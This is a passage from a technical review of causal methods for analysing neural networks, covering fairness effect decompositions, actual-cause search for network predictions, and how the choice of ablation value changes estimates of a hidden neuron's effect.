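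The analyst therefore needs a causal model of society as well as the network. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a review of this approach, warns that fairness criteria that don't match the real causal relationships can lead to undesirable outcomes.

Counterfactual fairness also counts every causal path from the group to the decision as unfair. Zhang and Bareinboim separate the paths. In their example, a company hires only highly educated applicants, in an imagined society where education makes people less religious and religious people live closer to religious institutions. The company never looks at religion or address, but it hires fewer religious applicants, and a rejected applicant sues.

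Let x0 stand for non-believers and x1 for believers, W for where the applicant lives, and Z for education. The observed disparity is the hiring rate of believers minus that of non-believers. Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects that together account for it. The direct and indirect effects are of the kind that Reddy and colleagues later used to train networks, with religion as the feature that changes and address as the feature it influences. The third, the *spurious effect*, is the difference in hiring that would remain between the two groups if everyone were a non-believer. It comes from common causes such as education, which ordinary causal effects leave out. The three combine in what the paper calls the causal explanation formula:

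disparity = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

with the indirect and direct effects measured among believers. The last term has a minus sign because it is the change in a believer's chances if the employer saw a non-believer instead.

In a simulation of the hiring example with 5,000 applicants, the company hired every non-believer and no believers, a disparity of −1. The direct and indirect effects were 0 and the spurious effect was −1, which supports the company's defence that education explains the gap. Whether that makes the policy fair is a legal and moral question, since employers can also use a legitimate-looking criterion as a proxy for belief.

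A second simulation had almost no disparity (0.009) because the direct and indirect effects, each about 0.8 in size, cancelled out. A check of hiring rates alone would have missed both effects. The fairness condition in Sun and colleagues' repairs is this type of check, since it limits the difference between groups in the probability of a given prediction.

When no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the variables, the effects can be estimated from ordinary records. For the direct effect, the analyst first finds d(w, z), the hiring rate of believers minus that of non-believers among applicants with address w and education z. The effect is a weighted average of these differences:

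Σ d(w, z) × P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x)

where the sum runs over all addresses and education levels, and x is the group under study.

The result is an estimate for a population, not a proof about every possible applicant, and it depends on the causal diagram the analyst has drawn. If the true direct effect is not zero, the decision must depend directly on religion. But a direct effect of zero doesn't show that religion plays no role, because the employer might favour believers in one town and reject them in another, and the two effects could cancel out. The method treats the decision-maker, whether a neural network or a hiring committee, as a black box, so it doesn't measure what hidden neurons do.

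Later researchers kept the split into direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) defines fairness as the absence of each of these routes in the causal model, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses all three effects.

### Robustness to causes of the input

The usual robustness property allows any small change to the pixels. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) instead defines the permitted changes by what could have caused them. A photograph of a digit is caused by the digit itself, the writer's style, and things someone can manipulate, such as the digit's position in the frame. A valid change is an intervention on the manipulable causes that leaves the other causes unchanged. Moving a digit a few pixels sideways is a single small intervention, although it changes many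 pixels by a large amount.

Deep CAMA learns to generate an image from the digit, the style and the manipulation. During training on clean images, the manipulation is set to zero. To classify a new image, the system finds the digit that best explains it. It can also adapt to unlabelled test images by adjusting only the parts of the model that represent the manipulation.

On shifted digits, deep CAMA was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network before this adaptation and clearly more accurate after it. Adapting to horizontal shifts also helped with vertical ones, whereas training an ordinary network on one type of shift made it worse at the other. These results are accuracies on test images and prove nothing about a whole region of inputs. The causal model describes how images arise, and the hidden neurons of the networks that implement it have no causal role of their own.

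### Actual causes

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what caused that refusal, and average effects or population disparities don't tell them. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* for questions about single events. In Halpern's modified version of 2015, a set of variables with their actual values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

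- **AC1:** The variables had those values, and the outcome occurred.
- **AC2:** Changing the variables to some other values would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at their actual values. The variables held fixed are called the *contingency*.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The definition includes a contingency because changing a cause can trigger a second change that hides the effect of the first. Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst set the contingency to values that never occurred. The modified version allows only values that actually occurred, so nothing counts as a cause merely because of an invented situation.

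Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply the definition to a network that predicts whether a borrower will default. It receives five yes-or-no features: high income (X1), negative cashflow (X2), high expenses (X3), unsecured exposure (X4) and a guarantor (X5). A structural causal model relates them:

- X3 = X1 ⊕ U3
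- X2 = (X3 and not X1) ⊕ U2
- X4 = (X2 and not X5) ⊕ U4

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two". Each U is a background factor that reverses the rule when it equals 1. One applicant has a high income, negative cashflow, high expenses, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's risk score is 0.66, and the bank classifies anything from 0.5 upwards as high risk. For this applicant U2 and U4 are 1 and U3 is 0, so changing each feature has these results:

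| Feature changed | What else changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| High expenses removed | Nothing | Low risk (score 0.41) |
| Negative cashflow removed | Unsecured exposure appears | High risk |
| Negative cashflow removed, exposure held at its actual value | Nothing | Low risk |
| High income removed | High expenses disappear | High risk |
| Unsecured exposure added | Nothing | High risk |
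| Guarantor added | Unsecured exposure appears | High risk |

High expenses are therefore an actual cause of the classification, with no contingency needed. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, with unsecured exposure as the contingency. No other single feature or set of features is a minimal cause.

A different type of explanation is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the classification, whatever values the other features take. Here that set is negative cashflow and high expenses. This explanation doesn't show that changing either one can be enough to reverse the decision.

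The example also shows how much the causal model affects which features count as causes. Gaining a guarantor or fixing a negative cashflow creates unsecured exposure in this model because U4 = 1 reverses the rule for this applicant in every situation. That result seems odd. The applicant's data also fit a model in which U4 represents a factor that keeps the exposure at zero, and in that model negative cashflow would be a cause without any contingency.

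### Finding every cause

In a search for causes, each feature can have one of three roles: part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value as part of the contingency, or natural, meaning that it follows its structural equation. With n features there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features. In an earlier short version of the paper, Strobel and colleagues describe their solution as reducing the search to a verification problem. The full algorithm works as follows:

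1. Take the candidate causes in order of size, starting with single features. Skip any candidate that contains a cause already found, which enforces AC3.
2. Set the candidate's features to their opposite values, and leave the role of every other feature undecided. If a feature has the same value whether it is natural or held fixed, its interval is that single value. Otherwise the interval covers both possibilities.
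3. Propagate the intervals through the structural equations and then through the network. To do this, replace the logical operations with arithmetic that agrees with them on 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes ab, and a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab.
4. If the whole output interval is at or above the threshold, discard the region, because no contingency in it can reverse the decision. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the candidate is a cause.
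5. If the interval includes values on both sides, choose an undecided feature and split the region in two, with the feature natural in one part and held fixed in the other. Then go back to step 3 for each part.
6. After finding a cause, keep searching for a smaller contingency, and discard regions that can't contain one.

For negative cashflow, only unsecured exposure remains uncertain. The first output interval is inconclusive, so the algorithm splits on that feature. It discards the part where exposure is natural and confirms the part where exposure is held at its actual value. For high expenses, no other feature changes, so the interval is the single number 0.41 and the algorithm doesn't need to split.

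Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes and returns exactly the set of minimal causes, each with a smallest possible contingency. In the worst case it is slower than checking every combination, because it also examines regions that are still undecided. It saves time only when it can discard large regions early.

The tests used random causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. The new algorithm completed all nine runs at every size up to 28 features. At 30 features a third of the runs timed out, and at 34 all of them did. Checking every combination worked up to 20 features, where it took a median of 92.0 seconds against 5.8 for the new algorithm. The two methods found the same causes whenever both finished. A heuristic search was faster on models with up to ten features but failed completely from 16 features up.

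Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had several minimal causes, 13.0% had one and 18.3% had none. A run could have none because the test treated any score within 0.3 of the actual one as the same outcome, and sometimes no permitted change moved the score further. Since most runs had several causes, there is good reason not to report only the first one found. But a complete list isn't always a usable explanation, since the runs produced 10,885 causes in total and about 40% of them involved more than eight features.

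### Ignoring how the features depend on one another

The case study concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main US food-assistance programme. Each year, officials reinvestigate a sample of households to check whether the original decision about benefits was correct. Strobel and colleagues trained a network on the government's data to predict which households' decisions contain errors, then asked why it flagged particular households for review.

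The network receives 20 yes-or-no features. Ten are basic facts, such as whether a household has an elderly member, and the other ten follow from them under federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true exactly when at least one of two basic features is true. The algorithm found every minimal cause for each of the 11 distinct profiles of flagged households in the test data, in a median of 4.6 seconds.

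The researchers then repeated the search as if all 20 features were independent. The median number of causes per profile rose from 23 to 50. When they recomputed the dependent features correctly, 14.9% of these causes were spurious, because the change no longer reversed the prediction. Another 14.8% matched a true minimal cause. The remaining causes, roughly 70%, still reversed the prediction but included more features than necessary.

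Ignoring dependencies can also hide small causes. For a second loan applicant, income alone is a cause, because changing it also changes expenses and cashflow, and this is enough to reverse the decision. An analysis that treats the features as independent finds only causes with two features.

Whether the spurious causes are mistakes depends on the question being asked, because Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a feature of the world and a number entered into a program applies here too. The "spurious" causes are true of the network as a function, since entering the altered features directly would change its output. But they are wrong about what would happen if a household's circumstances changed, since no household can have an elderly member without having "an elderly or disabled member".

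The study is a better test of the algorithm than of the reviews. The network was right 62.8% of the time, while always guessing the more common of "error" and "no error" would be right 60.3%. Some of the causes also include a derived feature such as "eligible", which nobody can change without changing the facts it is derived from.

### Responsibility and images

Actual causes can differ in strength. Halpern's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of variables in the smallest contingency. For the first loan applicant, high expenses have a responsibility of 1 and negative cashflow has 1/2. The algorithm gives these numbers with no extra computation, because it already finds the smallest contingency.

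The same idea can rank the parts of an image. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bird" if it can see either the head or a wing. Covering the head alone changes nothing, but if the wing is already covered, covering the head removes the label. One other part has to be covered first, so the head has a responsibility of 1/2, and so does the wing. A patch of sky has none. (The contingency here is a covered wing, which didn't occur in the actual picture. This follows the older versions of the definition.)

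The picture also has two separate explanations, since either part is enough for the label. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening published a method in 2025 for finding several such explanations. According to Strobel and colleagues, it computes multiple actual causes by repeatedly querying the classifier, and it assumes that the features are independent. That assumption is more reasonable for images than for household records. The method needs only the classifier's answers, so it works on a network whose weights are secret.

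### Where hidden neurons appear in the search

Strobel and colleagues' algorithm uses the inside of the network only to calculate bounds, with an interval for each hidden neuron on the way to the output. The candidate causes and contingencies all come from the input features, and the network is one fixed function at the end of the causal model. The algorithm can therefore find that high expenses caused a classification, but it can't identify a hidden neuron as the cause.

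The definition also covers hidden neurons. They are endogenous variables in the network's own causal model, so AC1 to AC3 can apply to them, just as verifiers can check claims about circuits. The obstacle is the search, because a neuron's activation can take infinitely many values, unlike a yes-or-no feature, which has only one alternative. Strobel and colleagues point out that with continuous variables, finding every minimal cause is no longer a finite search, and the analyst must first decide which interventions to allow. Network size is also a problem. The algorithm reached its time limit at around 30 features, and the network in the food-assistance study, which is small by current standards, has 384 hidden neurons.

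## Why causal analysis usually stops at the inputs

Sun and colleagues observed in 2022 that causal analysis typically runs from the input to the prediction, but they didn't say why. Part of the explanation is that the number of neurons and the continuous range of their activations make it hard to search for actual causes. Other reasons appear in papers on attribution, verification and explanation, either as arguments or as assumptions built into a method. Most of them are good reasons, but only for some purposes.

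### What the data record

Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the hidden neurons from their causal model. They argue that only the input and output layers are "observables" in practice, because the training data supply inputs and outputs. A dataset of handwritten digits, for example, contains images and labels but not the activations of hidden neurons.

But anyone who has the network's weights can fill in that column by running the network on the same data.

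The restriction does apply to people who can only query a model. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied mainly on this type of access, in which the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Auditors with "white-box" access can also see the weights, activations and gradients. In principle, a query-only auditor could use Chattopadhyay and colleagues' fast approximation, which needs only outputs. The outputs would need a dozen or more decimal places, because the method takes steps of about a millionth and measures differences on the scale of the step squared. But the auditor couldn't set a hidden neuron to a chosen value. This limit comes from the auditor's lack of access, so it doesn't apply when the network's owner does the analysis.

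### Names and meanings

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) concede that a network's structure and weights already give a causal model of all its neurons, but they consider this model a poor explanation, though technically correct. Telling someone that a particular neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian is of little use to them. If that person can change only neurons, they also can't ask what difference the pedestrian's head made.

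Inputs such as income and age don't have this problem. A loan applicant knows what "high expenses" means and may be able to reduce them, but nobody can change h2 in the world. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes, which makes them hard to name. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal methods for looking inside networks, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

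Inputs are much harder to interpret when they are pixels, because the brightness of one pixel means very little by itself. A person repairing a network also needs to know which weights to change, but doesn't need to know what they represent. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict income, and the 11th neuron of its third hidden layer stood out as a contributor to gender bias. They could make that neuron a candidate for repair without finding out what it represented.

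### Requirements about inputs and outputs

People usually specify how a network should behave, and verifiers work from these specifications. VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing queries for verifiers, including those in the annual competition. Its first version has variables only for the input and output of a single network.

In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add a command called declare-hidden, which names a set of values computed inside the network so that a query can put conditions on them. They still maintain that a query should constrain the function a network computes, not the details of the file that stores it. One of their reasons is that exporting a model again can rename or rearrange its internal parts, so any query that mentions those parts may need rewriting.

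Even the new command only lets us observe neurons, not change their values. A VNN-LIB query asks whether any input makes all the stated conditions true at once. For the small network with binary inputs, no input makes h1 equal to 0 and y equal to 1, so a verifier could prove that y is 0 whenever h1 is 0. But if we force h1 to 0 on the input (1, 0), h2 is still 1, which keeps h3 at 0 and y at 1. The proof therefore applies only to the network as it normally runs, not to the network with h1 ablated.

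A requirement about outputs determines which effect to measure, but the analyst can still choose which cause to study. For example, Sun and colleagues define unfairness, backdoors and safety violations entirely by inputs and outputs, but they force the value of a hidden neuron and measure the amount of bad behaviour as the outcome.

### One function, two networks

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives a more principled reason for stopping at the inputs. It calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and its *implementation invariance* axiom requires an attribution method to give identical scores for both. The paper argues that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the input features, and that this task makes no reference to how the network calculates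 the output. A method that breaks the axiom may give scores that reflect unimportant details of the model.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' input effects satisfy the axiom, since they depend only on the function from inputs to output. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the same test to interactions between features. It objects to an earlier method that infers interactions from a network's first layer, because two networks can compute the same function yet have very different first layers.

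The effects of hidden neurons don't satisfy any such axiom. Compare the small network with an even simpler one, which has a single hidden neuron k = ReLU(x1) and the output y = k. On the four binary inputs, both networks return x1. In both, raising x1 from 0 to 1 has an average effect of 1, and raising x2 has an effect of 0. Ablating the neuron that copies x1 gives different results:

| x1 | x2 | Normal output of both networks | Small network with h1 forced to 0 | Simpler network with k forced to 0 |
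|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation lowers the average output by 1/4 in the small network and by 1/2 in the simpler one, although h1 and k have the same equation and the same activation on every input. The difference comes from h2, which keeps the output at 1 on the input (1, 0). (The two networks are equivalent only if the inputs are always 0 or 1. On the input (1/2, 0), the small network returns 1 and the simpler one returns 1/2.)

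Whether this difference is a defect depends on the analyst's goal. Suppose x1 is an applicant's gender. An analyst who wants to know whether gender affects the decision needs the same answer for both networks, and the input effects provide it. But removing the influence of gender requires changing the two networks differently. Cutting k is enough in the simpler network, but in the small one, cutting h1 leaves the output dependent on gender whenever x2 is 0. An invariant method can't reveal this difference, because it gives both networks the same scores.

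Harradon and colleagues show that the function a network computes determines little about its hidden activations. We can insert a layer that multiplies the activations by a matrix, followed by one that multiplies them by its inverse. The final output stays the same, but the activations between the two layers can be almost any mixture of the original ones. A neuron's effect in one network therefore need not carry over to another that behaves identically.

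Explanations may not be unique even within one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits, or subsets of a network's components, can each reproduce its behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) searched larger models for such alternatives and found more for uncertain answers than for confident ones. In one of its experiments, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs. Input explanations have a milder version of this problem, since most predictions in Strobel and colleagues' tests had several minimal causes.

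### Neurons that cause one another

Chattopadhyay and colleagues can reuse the same means and covariances for every intervention only because they assume that no input causes another. Sun and colleagues make the same assumption, but only about the input layer. The assumption is false between hidden layers, because neurons in one layer help determine the values of neurons in the next. For example, h3 in the small network averages 1/2 over the four inputs, but forcing h1 to 0 raises that average to 3/4.

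Forcing the neuron and recomputing everything after it gives the right answer without any assumption of independence, so the analyst loses only a shortcut. The shortcut still works within a single layer, because neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network don't cause one another. Forcing h1 has no effect on h2, so an analyst could treat the first hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network and apply the 2019 method from there, which still requires smooth activation functions.

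When one neuron affects another, their scores also overlap. All of h1's influence on y passes through h3, so the scores for h1 and h3 partly measure the same influence, and adding them would count it twice.

Harradon and colleagues raise a different worry, about correlated neurons. Intervening on one of them can produce a combination of activations that no input could produce, and the network's response to it may be misleading. For example, forcing h1 to 0 on the input (1, 0) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, a combination that none of the four inputs produces. The worry is legitimate, but it applies to inputs too, since setting one input while leaving the others alone can create a household that couldn't exist.

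### Numbers and combinations

Networks usually have far more neurons than inputs. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a network that predicts income has 13 inputs and 139 neurons, a collision-avoidance network has 5 inputs and 305 neurons, and a network that recognises items of clothing has 784 input pixels and 67,226 neurons.

Testing neurons one at a time is still practical at this scale, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of every hidden neuron in the income network in two minutes on a dual-core machine with 8 GB of memory. Testing every group is much harder, because 13 features form 8,192 possible sets, while 139 neurons form about 7 × 10⁴¹. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this rapid growth in the number of sets may be why exhaustive searches have rarely gone beyond single components.

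Groups of neurons matter because neurons can substitute for one another, as h2 does for h1 on the input (1, 0). Mueller and colleagues describe the same behaviour in language models, where removing one attention head (a component that carries information between words) can lead others to compensate. Testing components one at a time then underestimates what the removed one normally contributes. Sun and colleagues see a related risk that a wrong decision may be the collective result of all the neurons, in which case attributing it to every neuron wouldn't help anyone repair the network.

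Inputs can also act in combination, as the XOR function shows, and an image of 784 pixels has too many subsets to test them all. The argument from numbers is strongest for tabular data, which has few enough features to test every combination, and much weaker for images.

### Concepts instead of neurons

Two research groups had built causal models of the inside of a network four years before Sun and colleagues made their observation. Harradon and colleagues wanted variables that people could understand, so they replaced the neurons with "concepts" extracted from groups of activations.

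To find the concepts they used autoencoders, which are networks that compress data into a short code and then reconstruct the data from the code. They placed three or four of these at intervals in a trained image classifier and trained each one to meet three goals:

- The reconstructed activations should be close to the originals.
- The classifier should give nearly the same output when it runs on the reconstruction. This goal had much more weight than the first.
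- Each part of the code should be sparse, spatially smooth and independent of the other parts, in the hope that people would find it easier to interpret.

The code consists of small images, each showing where in the picture some feature is active. Harradon and colleagues treated each image as one concept. They ran the classifier on many pictures, set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1, and recorded the effect on later feature images. They also aimed to avoid impossible combinations by intervening on the code, which was meant to keep the decoded activations realistic.

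They then averaged each feature image to a single number, sorted the numbers into two bins, and fitted a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model in which each concept depends on those from the previous autoencoder. They used this model to calculate each concept's effect on the classification. For each value the concept could take, they calculated the probability of an outcome with the concept forced to that value and subtracted the outcome's probability without the intervention. They then averaged these differences.

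The experiments used a bird classifier and two pedestrian detectors. For one of the detectors, the largest expected effect of any concept was 0.175. The second largest was 0.097, for a concept that seemed to trace a person's outline. On one picture, this concept had the largest effect, 0.13. A concept that seemed to represent feet had an effect of only 0.0007, which suggests that the detector hardly relies on feet.

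The names "outline" and "feet" are interpretations of what pictures with similar feature images have in common. The researchers didn't separately test whether the "feet" concept responds only to feet. They also report no comparison between the effects that the Bayesian network predicts and those measured in the classifier. Repair is difficult too because the concepts belong to the autoencoders, so finding an influential one doesn't directly identify which of the classifier's weights to change.

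### A causal model of filters

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, analyzed the network's own components to find out how much each convolutional filter affects the predictions. A convolutional filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in an image. They describe the standard test at the time as removing a filter, retraining the network and comparing the accuracy. Repeating this for hundreds of filters takes a lot of computation.

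Their causal graph follows the architecture, with an arrow from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. A filter's response to an image is a grid of numbers, which they reduced to a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To learn the structural equations, they set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero, recorded the responses in later layers, and fitted linear regressions that predict each filter's number from the numbers in the previous layer. Full probability tables were infeasible because the table for a filter with 256 parents would have about 10⁷⁷ entries even if every parent had only two possible values.

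As a check, they classified the images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, with the fitted equations alone:

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of its causal model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 |

A causal model of a network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes, and by that standard Narendra and colleagues are generous in calling these results satisfactory. The causal model of LeNet5 is more accurate than LeNet5, so the two must disagree on at least 12% of the images. For ResNet32, the figure is at least 19%. Only the causal model of VGG19 has an accuracy similar to its network's, and that doesn't prove that the two give the same answers to the same images.

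In an earlier attempt at such a model, the researchers reduced each filter's response to one bit. The best regressions predicted the individual bits with an average accuracy of almost 99%, but the assembled model classified images worse than random guessing. The researchers suspect that a single bit discards too much information.

The researchers used the model of VGG19 to rank the filters in each layer by how much accuracy fell when they set a filter's value to zero. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 mattered most. They don't report setting the same filters to zero in VGG19 itself, which would have been the most direct test of the ranking.

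That test may also make the fitted model unnecessary, because an analyst can set a filter to zero in the network itself, run the images again and measure the exact effect without retraining. Retraining would instead measure how well the network could learn to manage without the filter. The regressions may take less compute, but they add an approximation error that direct intervention doesn't have. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, list other limits of the method, including the simplicity of its equations and its reliance on a fixed data set.

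### How accurate was the 2022 observation?

Sun and colleagues cite both papers, and two exceptions don't refute a claim about what causal analysis "typically" does.

For attribution, the claim was true almost by definition, since researchers there define an attribution as the effect of an input feature on the output. It was also reasonably accurate for fairness research, where the usual question is whether a person's group affects the decision, and for verification, where the standard query language had no way to refer to a hidden neuron.

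By contrast, the 2020 survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* already described the main idea of causal interpretability as modelling a network as an SCM and estimating the effect of each component. But its sample question, about the impact of the n-th filter of the m-th layer, is nearly the same as one in Narendra and colleagues' paper, so the survey may reflect a small body of work.

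The claim was wrong about the analysis of language models. Mueller and colleagues date the first interventions on neurons to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced neurons on or off in image generators and used gradients to modify the activations of language models. Others soon steered translation systems in the same way. The approach became widely known in 2020, when Vig and co-authors scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effects. By 2021, Finlayson and co-authors were intervening on neurons one at a time to measure how each changed the probability of a correct completion. Sun and colleagues cite none of this work on language models.

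Sun and colleagues also made a narrower, better-supported claim that it was still unclear how to use causality to repair a network. The repair methods they compare theirs with use other means, such as activation patterns or constraint solving, to select what to change, and some are limited to one layer at a time. In the studies of language models, researchers mostly tried to locate a behaviour rather than correct it, although in the same year, 2022, Meng and co-authors used causal analysis of whole layers to edit the facts a model had learned. By 2025, Vares and Johnson could divide causal repair methods into those that intervene on features and those that intervene on neurons, and they list Sun and colleagues' method under both.

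## Measuring the effect of one hidden neuron

To measure the effect of a hidden neuron, an analyst chooses an outcome to measure, a set of inputs, a value to force on the neuron, and a baseline for the outcome. For each input, the analyst forces the value, recomputes the later layers and records the outcome. The effect is the average outcome minus the baseline. Forcing a neuron doesn't change the earlier layers, so for each input the analyst can run the network up to a layer once and reuse the result for every neuron in that layer.

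The effect of a hidden neuron is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on choices such as the value the neuron is forced to take. With the four inputs of the small network equally likely, the average output is 1/2. Forcing h1 to 0 lowers it to 1/4, and forcing h1 to 1/2 raises it to 5/8.

### CARE's neuron score

Sun and colleagues call their repair method CARE, for causality-based repair. It gives each hidden neuron h the score

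score(h) = E[y | do(h = β)]

where β is the value forced on the neuron and y measures the fault to be repaired. The definition of y depends on the fault:

- For unfairness, the analyst runs two inputs that differ only in a protected feature such as gender. The outcome is the absolute difference between their prediction values for the favourable class.
- For a backdoor, the outcome is the prediction value for the class that the attacker chose.
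- For a safety violation, it is the prediction value for the desirable class. This looks backwards for a measure of bad behaviour, but the collision-avoidance networks in the safety tests take the action with the lowest score, so a high value counts against the desirable action.

In the fairness tests, Sun and colleagues sampled inputs by treating the features as independent and normally distributed, so the average includes many combinations of features that are rare or impossible among real applicants.

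The computation CARE needs is proportional to the number of neurons, and it used 12,400 samples for the income network's 139 neurons. If y lies between 0 and 1, 738 inputs are enough under Asiaee's sampling bound to estimate one neuron's score within 0.05. Estimating all 139 scores within that margin at once takes 1,725 inputs, and the same inputs can be used for every neuron.

The usual ACE subtracts a baseline, but CARE's score doesn't. Sun and colleagues say they changed the definition because most activations are continuous rather than binary, and because they are interested in faults rather than outputs. Neither reason justifies dropping the baseline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, keep one for continuous inputs.

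Subtracting the same number from every score, such as the ordinary average of y, wouldn't change the ranking, but subtracting a different number for each neuron can. Suppose that the small network's output is the fault and that β is 1. Then h1 and h2 tie with scores of 1. If we subtract from each neuron's score the average output when that neuron is forced to 0, h1 scores 3/4 and h2 scores 1/2.

The missing comparison also makes it hard to see which neurons have no effect, because their score is the ordinary average of y instead of 0. With β = 0, h1, h2 and h3 score 1/4, 1/2 and 1. h2 scores higher than h1, although removing h2 makes no difference and removing h1 halves the fault.

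CARE sorts the scores and takes the top 10% of neurons as candidates for repair. For unfairness, that may be the wrong end of the list. Suppose x1 is gender and y = 1 is the favourable decision. The small network then has an unfairness of 1, the maximum, because changing x1 always changes the decision. Forcing one neuron to a constant gives these scores:

| Neuron | Unfairness with β = 0 | Unfairness with β = 1 |
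|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 |

A constant carries no information about gender, so forcing a neuron that normally carries it tends to lower the score. All of gender's influence passes through h3, which scores 0 whatever β is. With β = 0 the highest score goes to h2, although silencing h2 leaves the unfairness as it was. Sun and colleagues don't specify β, so it isn't clear how their rankings avoid this problem. (Averaged over all the tests, CARE still removed more bad behaviour than the same search did with randomly chosen neurons.)

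### Which value to force

These are the average outputs of the small network for several ways of choosing the value:

| Value forced | On h1 | On h2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| The neuron's mean (1/2 for h1, 1/4 for h2) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Its value on a randomly drawn input | 0.625 | 0.625 |

h2 has no effect when measured by zero ablation, but an effect of 1/2 when measured by the difference between forcing it on and forcing it off. For h1, even the sign of the effect depends on the replacement value, since zero ablation lowers the output and mean ablation raises it.

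A sweep over many values explains the disagreement. For a between 0 and 1, the average output is (1 + 3a)/4 when we force h1 to a, and (1 + a)/2 when we force h2 to a. The line for h1 crosses the ordinary average of 1/2 at a = 1/3. Zero is below that point and the neuron's mean is above it. The line for h2 starts at 1/2 and only rises. A sweep multiplies the number of runs by the number of values, but it doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. (Mean ablation and random values agree in the table only because both lines are straight. In most networks the curves bend.)

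Zero is the most common replacement value, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), which also proposes using the neuron's most frequent value. For h2, the most frequent value is 0, so this method would also find no effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that forcing a neuron to any constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases in the next layer. For example, forcing h1 to 1/2 turns the sum inside h3 from 1 − h1 − h2 into 1/2 − h2. Forcing a neuron to zero requires no adjustment. In the paper's experiments, whether zero or the mean did less damage varied with the activation function, the training method and the order of removal.

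In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can therefore also disturb others that matter. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is more aggressive than mean ablation. In its experiments, preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

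Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a forced value can do damage. *Deletion* removes what the neuron normally tells later layers about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike any input it met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they force the constant that does the least damage, and find it by gradient descent. In the small network we can find it by hand. If the damage is the average squared change in the output, the results are:

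| Value forced | Damage from h1 | Damage from h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.188 | 0.031 |
| Value on a randomly drawn input | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Best constant (1/3 for h1, 0 for h2) | 0.167 | 0 |

By this measure, the network needs h1 but does not need h2 at all. The choice of outcome matters because, as the table shows, forcing h1 to 1/3 leaves the average output at exactly 1/2 but changes the output on three of the four inputs.

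Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as random values. Most of what the older methods measured was therefore spoofing. But the best constant measures how well the network could do without the component's information, so finding out what a neuron does when it is fully on requires a different value.

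We can ask an even more specific question by taking the neuron's replacement value from a chosen input. To follow the influence of x1, we can patch in the value that the neuron takes when x1 is flipped and x2 stays the same. Patching h1 this way changes the output on three of the four inputs, while patching h2 changes it on only one. Li and Janson consider such patches perhaps the best of the earlier methods, and the results of their own method agree with those of the patches more closely than zero ablation's do (a rank correlation of 0.907 against 0.590). They object that good pairs of inputs are hard to construct for many tasks, and that a value taken from a similar input can still reveal information about the original one.

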